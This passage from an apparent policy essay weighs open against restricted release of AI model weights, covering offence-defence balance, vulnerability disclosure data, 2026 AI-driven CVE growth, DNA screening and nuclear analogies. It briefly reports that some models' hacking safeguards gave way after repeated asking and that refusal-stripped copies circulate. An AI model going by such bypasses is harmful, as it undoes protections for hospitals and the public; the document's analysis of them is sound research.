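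The results depend heavily on several assumptions. Commey considers the most important to be that general benefits are always greatest with minimally restricted weights and smallest with controlled access. The simulation varies the size of these differences but never reverses them. If hosted access already gives the public nearly everything it wants from AI, controlled access should do better than it does here. In the settings with the smallest differences, controlled access won 31.5 per cent of the time.

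The success of safeguarded weights also depends on how well the safeguards work. The main set of runs assumes that they deter between 30 and 85 per cent of opportunistic misuse, but recent tests of hacking give little support for this. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro did refuse a task, asking again a few times was enough. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, and Kimi K3 did so too. Casual users may also be able to download a copy with the refusals already removed. If the safeguards deter almost nobody, publishing with them is not very different from publishing without them, which was the policy that won least often.

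Another assumption is that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. That is reasonable for theft, but an open release gives both a comparable model on the same day. If open releases are the main source of substitutes, the gap between λS and λD will be smaller than the argument about sophisticated attackers suggests, and restriction will favour those attackers less. The constant rates are also a simplification, because the measurements above look more like a fairly predictable wait of several months than a steady chance of success from the first day. Defenders can plan around a predictable wait more easily.

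The basic version of the model also assumes that everyone can use published weights effectively as soon as they come out. When Commey added delays, publishing immediately with safeguards beat the defender-first window only if defenders began using the weights effectively before sophisticated attackers did. An understaffed clinic seems unlikely to do that before a professional gang.

Finally, readers must supply their own figure for the harm a catastrophe would do, and the model can't be used to check whose figure is right. Readers who believe that one engineered pandemic would be intolerable can enter a very large figure and get a result that favours controlled access, while those who think such a pandemic far-fetched can enter a small one and get a result that favours publication.

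Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured properly, including how long each group needs to find a substitute, how much harm casual attackers would do, and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. The list omits the lag between closed and open models, which researchers measure most carefully, because that lag shows only when weights appear. A developer who announces a head start could collect some of the missing figures by recording how many of its chosen defenders have installed repairs after one, three and six months. Without such records, nobody can tell whether the head start succeeded or only gave some large organisations a better model than everyone else for a while.

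## Attack and defence in computer security and biology

Whether to delay access to the hospital model depends on whether a year with it would let attackers do more harm than it would let defenders prevent. This is a question about the offence-defence balance, which describes whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. The term comes from the study of war, where scholars argued about whether weapons such as the machine gun made it easier to invade a country or to defend one.

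Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, informally define the offense-defense balance as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. They point out that there are many such balances, because this relative ease depends on what the attacker wants and who the two sides are. The same AI model could favour the defenders of a web browser but the attackers of a rural clinic. People also use the term for different things, such as how much damage attacks do or how tempting it is to launch one. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) therefore suggests focusing less on which side is ahead and more on shifting the balance towards defence. That is good advice for deciding what research to fund, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model still needs to know which side it would help.

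### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that when attackers and defenders both get a better tool, the effects often don't cancel out. For example, a wall along a country's whole border is far more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an invader can go round the half wall.

Their model of software flaws works in a similar way. Let N be the number of flaws in a program, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defender finds and fixes. If the two search independently, each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (N − D)/N of being one that the defender missed. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect to have:

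usable flaws = A × (N − D)/N

Suppose the hospital software has 100 flaws and both sides find the same number.

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker at first and the defender later. When both sides find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so most of the attacker's discoveries still work. Once the defender has found nearly every flaw, the attacker has few left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

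Supporters of broad defence can use this result to argue that enough searching eventually makes software safe, and supporters of restriction can argue from it that security may get worse first. A head start would let defenders get through some of that period before attackers begin.

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use the same AI tool, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automated searching was ambiguous for this reason. In the long run, they expected it to favour defence decisively if defenders could find most flaws in their systems faster than programmers introduced new ones.

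However, the model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. If the hospitals know about 90 flaws but have fixed only 20, an attacker who finds 90 can use about 72 of them instead of 9. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations with weak security, adds that the hopeful part of the result assumes companies will invest in defence. If the hospitals find and fix only half as many flaws as the attacker finds, the number the attacker can use keeps growing until it has found all 100, of which 50 still work.

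### Hazards with and without a quick fix

Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately, allow some time for a repair and then publish. When OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, it called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term borrowed from this practice. One of two students who had reproduced the model complained that security researchers often wait only about a month, whereas OpenAI was taking several.

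Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the comparison with computer security misled people. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because of some convenient features of software. Attackers may well find the flaw on their own, so secrecy protects little. The maker can often write a fix within weeks, which removes the flaw completely and which many computers install automatically.

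Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix than flaws in software. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. Publishing such findings was normal in his field, but locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Their objection had some merit, because the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building.

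Pathogens can be even harder to defend against. Researchers still have no HIV vaccine after decades of work, so publishing instructions for making a similarly difficult virus might help attackers without giving doctors anything they could use. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication could do more good if researchers could develop a treatment reasonably soon.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse was more like flaws in locks than flaws in software, because it exploits social habits that no company can fix with an update. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone and obtain money, and people have good reasons to trust a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant share of cases. They left out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress,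 so this is not an argument for secrecy overall.

Publishing the hospital model would also differ from publishing a single flaw. A researcher can make sure that a repair exists before disclosing a flaw, but publishing a model that finds flaws also reveals, in effect, every flaw it will find in programs that nobody has yet checked. The nearest equivalent to responsible disclosure would be to give defenders a head start and publish the model only after the repairs.

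### The record before 2026

The best precedent for broad access is probably the fuzzer, a freely available program that feeds other programs huge amounts of malformed input and records what makes them crash. After the Heartbleed vulnerability, Google set up OSS-Fuzz, a free service that runs fuzzers continuously on important open-source projects. According to Google, by August 2023 the service had helped find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities across about 1,000 projects.

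Attackers and defenders had much the same tools, and the defenders used them very well. But Google paid for the computing, and its reports included the input that caused the crash, which made the problem easy to reproduce. A fuzzer also leaves the attacker with a lot to do, because the attacker must still turn the crash into an exploit that can break into a hospital's systems, for example. Some recent AI models can both find the flaw and write the exploit.

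Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and other economists at Carnegie Mellon University measured the effects of disclosing software flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared the dates on which flaws became public with the dates on which software makers released patches (repairs). At any given moment, a maker that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Secrecy therefore delays patches, because makers feel less pressure to release them.

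The attackers' side is harder to observe. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used 14 honeypots, decoy computers that have no legitimate visitors, so that any attempt to exploit a flaw on them is an attack. They chose 328 flaws at random and counted the attacks on each during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Some flaws were still secret, some were public without a patch, and others had a patch. Comparing the changes over time gave these estimates:

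| Event | Change in attacks per computer per day |
|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a flaw that has no patch | 0.74 more |
| The maker patches a flaw that is already public | 0.48 fewer |
| The maker patches a flaw that was secret until then | 0.25 more, though this could be chance |

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes by comparing the repaired program with the old one. On average, the first attack came 40 days after a flaw became public without a patch, but only 16 days when the patch came out at the same time.

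These figures are rough because only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, and some of the results changed with the statistical method. Decoys also can't detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation. The study counted attempted attacks, which fail on patched computers. Sixteen days was plenty of time for a computer that updated itself, but very little for a hospital that had to test each update first.

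The same researchers' theoretical work favoured a compromise between permanent secrecy and immediate publication. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public body that chooses how long to protect a software maker from disclosure of a flaw. A deadline gives the maker time to write a patch and a reason to write it promptly.

### The flood of 2026

A public catalogue gives each known software flaw a number, called a CVE. In February 2026 FIRST, an association of security teams, forecast about 59,000 new entries for the year. In June, Salivio's *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (2026) reported the revised figure. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. Another count was slightly lower, but both are about twice the 48,150 recorded in all of 2025.

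FIRST's researchers thought that people were finding more of the flaws already in software, not that software had suddenly got worse. A VulnCheck researcher credited AI with most of the increase. This is partly good news, because defenders can repair only the flaws they know about.

Attackers use only a small share of the flaws on record. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found 495 flaws that were first known to be exploited in the first half of the year, equal to about 1.4 per cent of those newly recorded in that period. Some of the 495 were years old, so this isn't quite the chance that a new flaw will be exploited. The number of exploited flaws rose by 10 per cent from the previous six months, while the number of new records rose by 45 per cent. Attackers exploited a similar share of the flaws found with AI, 14 out of 1,061, or 1.3 per cent.

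By mid-November the share of flaws that had been exploited was still about 1.4 per cent. But if that share holds steady as the total grows, the number of exploited flaws rises, from 700 out of 50,000 to 1,400 out of 100,000. Attackers also seem to be getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

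Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports similar findings from Google's threat researchers, who use a narrower count. They knew of 141 flaws that had been disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They suspected that attackers were using AI more to study patches and announcements than to discover flaws, and then attacking computers whose owners had not updated them. Arora and colleagues inferred the same behaviour, at a slower pace, from their decoys.

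A hospital can't install 100,000 patches and doesn't need to. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to look beyond a flaw's severity score and ask whether anyone is exploiting it, whether their own systems are exposed and how much damage an attack would do. A bank has staff who can answer those questions every day, but a clinic may rely on a contractor who visits once a week.

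In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

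This report complicates the arguments of both sides. Open models are helping real attackers, which supporters of broad release have to count as a harm. But restrictions on the strongest models had not prevented the rise, and the NCSC recommended ordinary security work as the remedy.

### Too many findings and too few repairs

Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software shows how far repair can lag behind discovery. In September, Anthropic's public ledger of what its models find claimed 26,153 findings, of which 202 were fixed, according to Garrity's (2026) article for VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. VulnCheck's follow-up, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reports that by 2 November the number of findings had grown by almost 12,000 and the number marked as fixed by 15, to 217. The follow-up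 review, which Poireault (2026) covered in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, counted another 4,866 findings that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

Comparing 217 with 37,966 is unfair to Anthropic, because most of the 37,966 are candidates that nobody outside the company had checked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed about 94 per cent. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Those companies have engineers to do the repairs, so the ledger may omit the programme's best results.

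A fairer comparison is with the roughly 5,100 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to maintainers. By the ledger's figures, the maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later figure of 629 confirmed repairs, or about 12 per cent.

Many of the maintainers are volunteers, and each report takes up their time even when it is wrong. VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a very widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. Experts quoted in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) also consider repair the real bottleneck.

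On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that the company would cut the time before it publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. EconoTimes gives January 2027 as the planned start for serious flaws. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers with their own AI will soon find the same flaw. The research from Carnegie Mellon also suggests that deadlines make companies work faster. But a volunteer with fifty reports and a full-time job may be unable to work faster, and attackers can also read the reports once the deadline passes.

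### Saxe's case against restriction

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that limiting access to these models makes everyone less safe. He makes the familiar points that defenders outnumber attackers and control their own software, and claims that defenders also own far more AI chips. He adds that a skilled team of attackers can already get into any organisation it wants, so such teams gain less from AI than defenders do. In July, he saw no sign of the crisis that supporters of restriction had led people to expect.

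Saxe wants hosted models with the best hacking abilities to be widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. He reasons that attackers will mostly avoid a monitored service, while defenders have nothing to hide. He also wants American companies to publish the weights of stronger models, although he accepts that attackers would benefit, because otherwise much of the democratic world may come to depend on Chinese models that run commands on its servers.

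His case for broad hosted access is the better of the two. Hosted access gives the contractor a tool without giving the gang a permanent copy, and the evidence from software makers supports his case. VulnCheck, which considers much of the talk about AI hacking overblown, also concluded that stronger models were for now more likely to help defenders. But the NCSC found attackers using resold access, so monitoring does not keep all of them out. Saxe's point about skilled teams also does not apply to beginners, who have much more to gain.

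Saxe's point that what matters is who adopts AI, how and how fast is also a problem for his argument. He lists the neglected jobs that let attackers in, such as removing administrators' login pages from the public internet, requiring a second proof of identity and replacing old software. Three well-known incidents fit the list closely:

- In February 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which handles payments for much of the American health system, and obtained data on about 190 million people. The head of its parent company told Congress that they had used stolen login details on a remote-access portal that did not ask for a second proof of identity.
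- In December 2024 a 19-year-old student used a stolen login to take the records of tens of millions of pupils from PowerSchool, a company that supplies software to schools.
- In November 2023 hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a small water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. American agencies said the group was targeting devices that were reachable from the internet and probably still had the maker's default password.

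None of these attackers needed to discover a new flaw, so a better tool for finding flaws would not have stopped them. An AI agent could do some of the neglected work, and Saxe hopes that it will. But someone still has to buy the agent, give it access to the network and decide whether to trust it with machines that keep patients alive. Large software companies can do this in weeks. Hospitals, schools and small utilities mainly lack people and money, and publishing a model's weights does not give them either.

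So restriction does hurt capable defenders, and Saxe is right to object to it, but lifting it would do little for the clinic.

### Biology without automatic updates

A vaccine resembles a software patch but takes much longer to deploy. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised it that December, after months of trials and manufacturing, and most people in the world had to wait longer. A better AI model might shorten the design stage from days to hours, but this would barely shorten the whole process.

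Better AI may not even make the design stage easy. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that a very capable protein model might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. If so, giving defenders the newest model does not guarantee that they can counter an attack designed with an older one. The paper identifies biotechnology as a field where the spread of models may pose an unacceptable risk.

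The hopeful half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result also seems less likely to apply to biology. Software has a limited number of flaws, so defenders can in principle fix nearly all of them, but nobody can prepare a separate vaccine for every possible virus. Defences that work against many diseases at once, such as cleaner indoor air, are more like the wall along the whole border, but they require building work across the country.

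All this shows that biology would favour a capable attacker, but not that AI can turn somebody into one. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is weak evidence that the models would help, so it matters what happens when novices actually try laboratory work.

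In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants attempted tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

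This is the best evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's point that a model's high test score does not mean people can use it to make a weapon. The models did well on tests of the material, but most participants still could not make the experiments work. However, so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The AI group did slightly better on most tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, a small hindrance, to 2.6 times, more than a doubling.

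The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best ones. And people with more skill may be a greater worry than novices. Shevlane and Dafoe expect published knowledge to make the biggest difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply it but could not have discovered it themselves. Someone with a biology degree may fit that description better than a beginner who struggles to keep cells alive.

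Anthropic's judgements of its newer models are less reassuring than the trial. The company uses a lower threshold for models that could help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

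These decisions determine which safeguards the company applies, and it can reasonably apply them before anyone has proved the danger. But the decisions are not evidence that a novice with Opus 5.5 could make a weapon. Repeating the trial with current models and more experienced participants would provide much more evidence about that. Until somebody does, the argument for restricting biological abilities depends mainly on how much harm a successful attack would cause.

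### Screening DNA orders

Defence is easier in biology than in computer security in one respect, because an attacker has to obtain physical materials. Companies that make DNA for researchers can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. A group of large suppliers has done this voluntarily since 2009.

Like other downstream defences, screening still works after a model has leaked. It also requires action from only a fairly small number of companies, whereas protecting the health system from hackers means changing how thousands of hospitals work. Both camps therefore tend to support it, and it would be useful even if AI made no difference to the risk.

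If screening is voluntary, a customer refused by one company can look for another that doesn't check. Screening therefore needs to be a legal duty for nearly every supplier, preferably in many countries. It also relies on recognising what is dangerous, which may become harder as AI helps people design unfamiliar proteins. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that screening software missed some AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins. They warned those responsible for the software, helped to improve it and then published their findings, withholding the riskiest details.

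They followed the computer security routine, and it worked because the weakness they had found was in software that the screening companies could patch. Nobody could have issued a similar fix if the discovery had been a virus that resists every vaccine.

Screening can still miss things, and it can't stop someone who already has what they need. Supporters of broad access can reasonably cite it against the claim that a dangerous model leads directly to a dangerous pathogen, but it isn't yet reliable enough to make the model's own safeguards unnecessary.

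### Why one access rule may not suit both

The case for broad defence depends on there being many useful defenders. In computer security, thousands of companies and volunteers can search their own code for flaws, and a repair that one of them writes can protect millions of people. In biology, most useful defenders already work in specialised laboratories, so vetted access would exclude far fewer of them.

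The case for restricting access to AI depends on AI making attacks easier, defenders being unable to keep up, and a single successful attack being intolerable. There is now good evidence that AI helps hackers, and many defenders can't keep up, but most successful attacks are survivable. In biology, the possible harm is much greater and defenders are slower, but the evidence that AI enables people to cause such harm is weak. Restriction also hinders defenders more in computer security, where the evidence of misuse is stronger, than in biology.

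A rule that covers every model above some level of computing power or general ability does not account for this difference. If it forbids publication in order to stop the few people who want to poison others, thousands of programmers lose a tool for finding flaws in software. If it allows publication so that programmers can protect their software, any information the model contains about pathogens is released too.

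Hosted access avoids this problem, because the provider can refuse requests on one subject and answer those on another. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried a different method for open-weight models. They removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of some small models, which remained poor at the subject even after extensive further training on it. The models could still use such information if a request included it, and it is uncertain whether the method would work as well on a much larger model that can work out what it was never taught.

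If it did, a developer could give software makers a head start with the hospital model and later publish a version with extensive knowledge of code and very little of pathogens. A regulator would then need separate tests for the two abilities. The hacking test would check how many hospitals had installed their repairs, and the biology test would check whether the model could help someone get past the steps where the novices failed.

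## The comparison with nuclear weapons

People who want to restrict powerful AI models often compare them with nuclear weapons, since hardly anyone thinks a private citizen should own plutonium. They use the comparison to argue that some technologies are too dangerous for general access, and that governments can stop such technologies from spreading. The second claim is more useful to them, because critics usually say that restrictions on AI would fail.

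### Weapon, secret, ingredient or power plant

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, has said that publishing the weights of big models is like letting people buy nuclear weapons at RadioShack, an American chain of electronics shops. He reasons that most groups can't train a powerful model because it costs too much, just as most can't build a bomb because they can't get fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Publishing the weights removes the cost obstacle, since retraining a finished model for a harmful purpose is much cheaper than training one. Hinton is therefore comparing weights with fissile material, which is fairer than comparing them with a bomb, because someone who downloads a model to help attack a hospital still has to break into the hospital.

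In March 2024, just after Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla defended the company on the social network X. Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, was worried about China rather than criminals. He asked Marc Andreessen, whose own firm had invested in the open-weight developer Mistral, whether he would open-source the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

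Andreessen replied by taking the comparison literally. If AI laboratories held something like the bomb, he wrote, they would need strict vetting of all their staff, hardened buildings and armed guards. He compared OpenAI's security to Swiss cheese and thought China could probably take what it wanted. This is a good reply to anyone who uses the comparison to defend the laboratories as they are, but it supports better security at least as much as it supports openness.

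The Manhattan Project had leaks too. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test. The Soviets still had to build a reactor and make the plutonium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished model. A leak from an AI laboratory could therefore be worse than the one Khosla had in mind.

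Hendrycks and colleagues, who make the fullest version of the comparison, think AI has more in common with nuclear, chemical and biological technology than with electricity or the printing press, because it could cause mass destruction as well as increase a country's power. They say that governments that secured uranium could negotiate treaties and limit the spread of the bomb, and that advanced AI chips now have similar strategic importance. Tracking those chips is one of their three nonproliferation measures.

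*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal for federal rules, borrows from the regulation of nuclear facilities instead. The US Department of Energy sorts these facilities into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. Under the proposal, federal agencies and national laboratories would publish a similar scale for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the companies developing the most advanced models and check the safeguards during development, with full access to the companies' facilities and models. Suppliers of AI for high-risk military work that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability.

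Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports a similar comparison by OpenAI's former safety lead, who wants releases of frontier models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". This version is mainly about how well a company looks after a dangerous model, and it could apply however many companies have one. Hinton and Hendrycks et al., by contrast, want fewer people to have such models at all.

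### How governments control the bomb

Governments control nuclear weapons mostly by controlling the material needed to make them. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and most uranium bombs need about 90 per cent. Enriching uranium to that level takes a large and expensive plant. Bombs can also be made from plutonium, but this requires a reactor to produce it and a chemical plant to extract it from the used fuel.

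Knowledge has been a much weaker barrier. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a bomb without access to classified information. They produced a credible design in about three years. If designs were the only obstacle, far more countries would have the bomb today.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps track of nuclear material. Governments declare what they have, and inspectors measure it, take samples and install seals and cameras. If enough material for a bomb goes missing, the inspectors try to notice early enough for other governments to respond, but they can't physically stop a government from making one. The agency puts the amount needed for one bomb at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

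The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In return, members have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and all members, including the five, agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

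In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty was not the only reason so few countries have the bomb, since allies such as West Germany and Japan also decided they could do without one because the United States protected them. Even so, the ban has a much better record than the arguments of critics of AI restriction would suggest, given how widely physicists understood the technology.

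The system has also failed in ways that bear on AI. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned how large the programme was only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then obtained wider powers, but only in countries that agree to them. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, add that enforcing the system has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. They think the system was "at least somewhat enforceable" because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

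### Point by point

| | Nuclear weapons | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Huge numbers of advanced chips for the newest models, far fewer to match or run an older one |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the file can copy it |
| Civilian value | Electricity and medicine, mostly from material unsuitable for a bomb | Work in almost every industry, often from the same weights that could help an attacker |
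| Defensive use | The threat of retaliation | Repairing software, and perhaps designing vaccines |
| Detection | Large plants, radioactive traces and test explosions | Large data centres for training, but few signs that somebody is running a downloaded model |

Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, because the techniques are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. This is a little too strong, since there is a bottleneck for training the newest model, though not for getting a model as good as last year's. Toner thinks export controls on chips are useless for stopping somebody from running eight of them in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can build the largest computing clusters, which may contain hundreds of thousands of chips.

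The biggest difference is that AI models can be copied. Stealing a bomb leaves the number of bombs in the world unchanged, but thieves who steal the hospital model can give copies to other gangs while the company still has its own. A single security failure can therefore do far more to spread AI than to spread nuclear weapons. This is a reason to guard the weights more carefully, but also to avoid making everything depend on guarding them. Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint.

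The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can offer its members nuclear power because ordinary reactor fuel needs much further processing before it can be used in a bomb. This separation isn't perfect, since in 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The hospital model, however, has no such separation between its peaceful and harmful uses. The closest equivalent to reactor fuel would be a model trained without texts on dangerous biology, like the small ones that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

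A country can use its own bomb to threaten retaliation, but not to stop another bomb from destroying a city. The hospital model, however, can remove the flaws that attackers would have used. Supporters of broad defence are right to stress this difference, because it makes denying people access much more harmful for AI than for bombs. The difference matters less for pathogens, where defence is slower.

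Nuclear work is also hard to hide. An enrichment plant leaves particles that inspectors can pick up on a cloth, and instruments around the world can register a test explosion. Training a frontier model takes a data centre large enough to show up in satellite images and electricity bills. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That is plausible for a company with a vast data centre, but somebody who runs a downloaded model on a rented server looks much like any other customer. Nuclear-style inspection therefore suits the companies that train the newest models far better than members of the public who might run older ones.

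### A bomb that needs less uranium every year

Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear technology kept improving, so that a small nuclear weapon needed less uranium and less enrichment every year. Controls would be fairly simple at first because governments could track large quantities of uranium and the most advanced enrichment plants. But soil naturally contains a little uranium, so the authorities would eventually have to scrutinise anyone with a large enough plot of land, and the controls would become more invasive and less effective.

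Some rough numbers show how quickly this could happen. The IAEA treats 10 tonnes of natural uranium as enough for a bomb, once enriched. Ordinary soil contains about 3 grams of uranium per tonne. Suppose that the amount needed falls tenfold every year and that a bomb-maker can extract all the uranium from the soil.

| Year | Natural uranium needed | Land that contains it, dug one metre deep |
|---|---|---|
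| 0 | 10 tonnes | 220 hectares |
| 1 | 1 tonne | 22 hectares |
| 2 | 100 kilograms | 2.2 hectares |
| 3 | 10 kilograms | 2,200 square metres |
| 4 | 1 kilogram | 220 square metres |
| 5 | 100 grams | 22 square metres |

At first, inspectors can concentrate on mines and enrichment plants. By the third year they have to worry about a small field, and by the fifth about a vegetable patch. If the amount halved every year instead, they would have to worry about a vegetable patch after about 17 years.

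The thought experiment isolates one feature of AI, the falling cost of reaching a fixed capability. The bomb stays equally destructive, and everyone who wants one still has to mine the uranium and build it. With AI, somebody can also publish the finished model, which would almost immediately bring about the change that the thought experiment spreads over five years. In this respect, Toner's comparison understates how hard control would be.

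She writes that the technology for making nuclear weapons has fortunately not progressed in this way. It did advance somewhat, however, with gas centrifuges that enrich uranium using a small fraction of the electricity older plants needed and fit into buildings that are easier to hide. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan obtained centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Nuclear controls survived this, but governments had decades to adjust them. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years. They fear that if nonproliferation is the main defence against AI misuse, a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could cause instability, especially if nobody has invested in other defences.

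Toner's thought experiment is strong evidence that indefinite control would fail, but it doesn't show that adaptation would succeed. If a vegetable patch could yield a nuclear bomb, a few years' warning would not help much, because nobody knows how to protect a city from one. People would have to abandon cities or accept constant surveillance through something like Bostrom's freedom tags. Adaptation is more promising for AI only because hospitals can repair software and governments can prepare for epidemics. Someone who thinks an engineered pathogen would be nearly as hard to stop as a bomb could accept everything Toner says about uranium and still want to delay the spread of AI models that could help create such pathogens for as long as possible.

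### Whether more holders make the world safer

Scholars of nuclear weapons have argued for decades about whether a few trusted holders are safer than many. Advocates of restricting AI often treat it as obvious that they are.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz defended the spread of nuclear weapons, an unpopular position, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He argued that leaders start conventional wars because they hope to win with losses they can bear. Nobody can have that hope against a country with nuclear weapons, because an attacker could never be sure of destroying all of them, and even a few surviving weapons could wreck the attacker's cities. Leaders on both sides therefore become cautious, even if they aren't wise or kind, as long as they want to keep their country and their power.

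Waltz preferred a gradual spread of nuclear weapons to either a rapid spread or none at all, because new nuclear states and their neighbours would have time to get used to the situation. He also suspected that Western fears about poorer countries came partly from an old imperial contempt for them.

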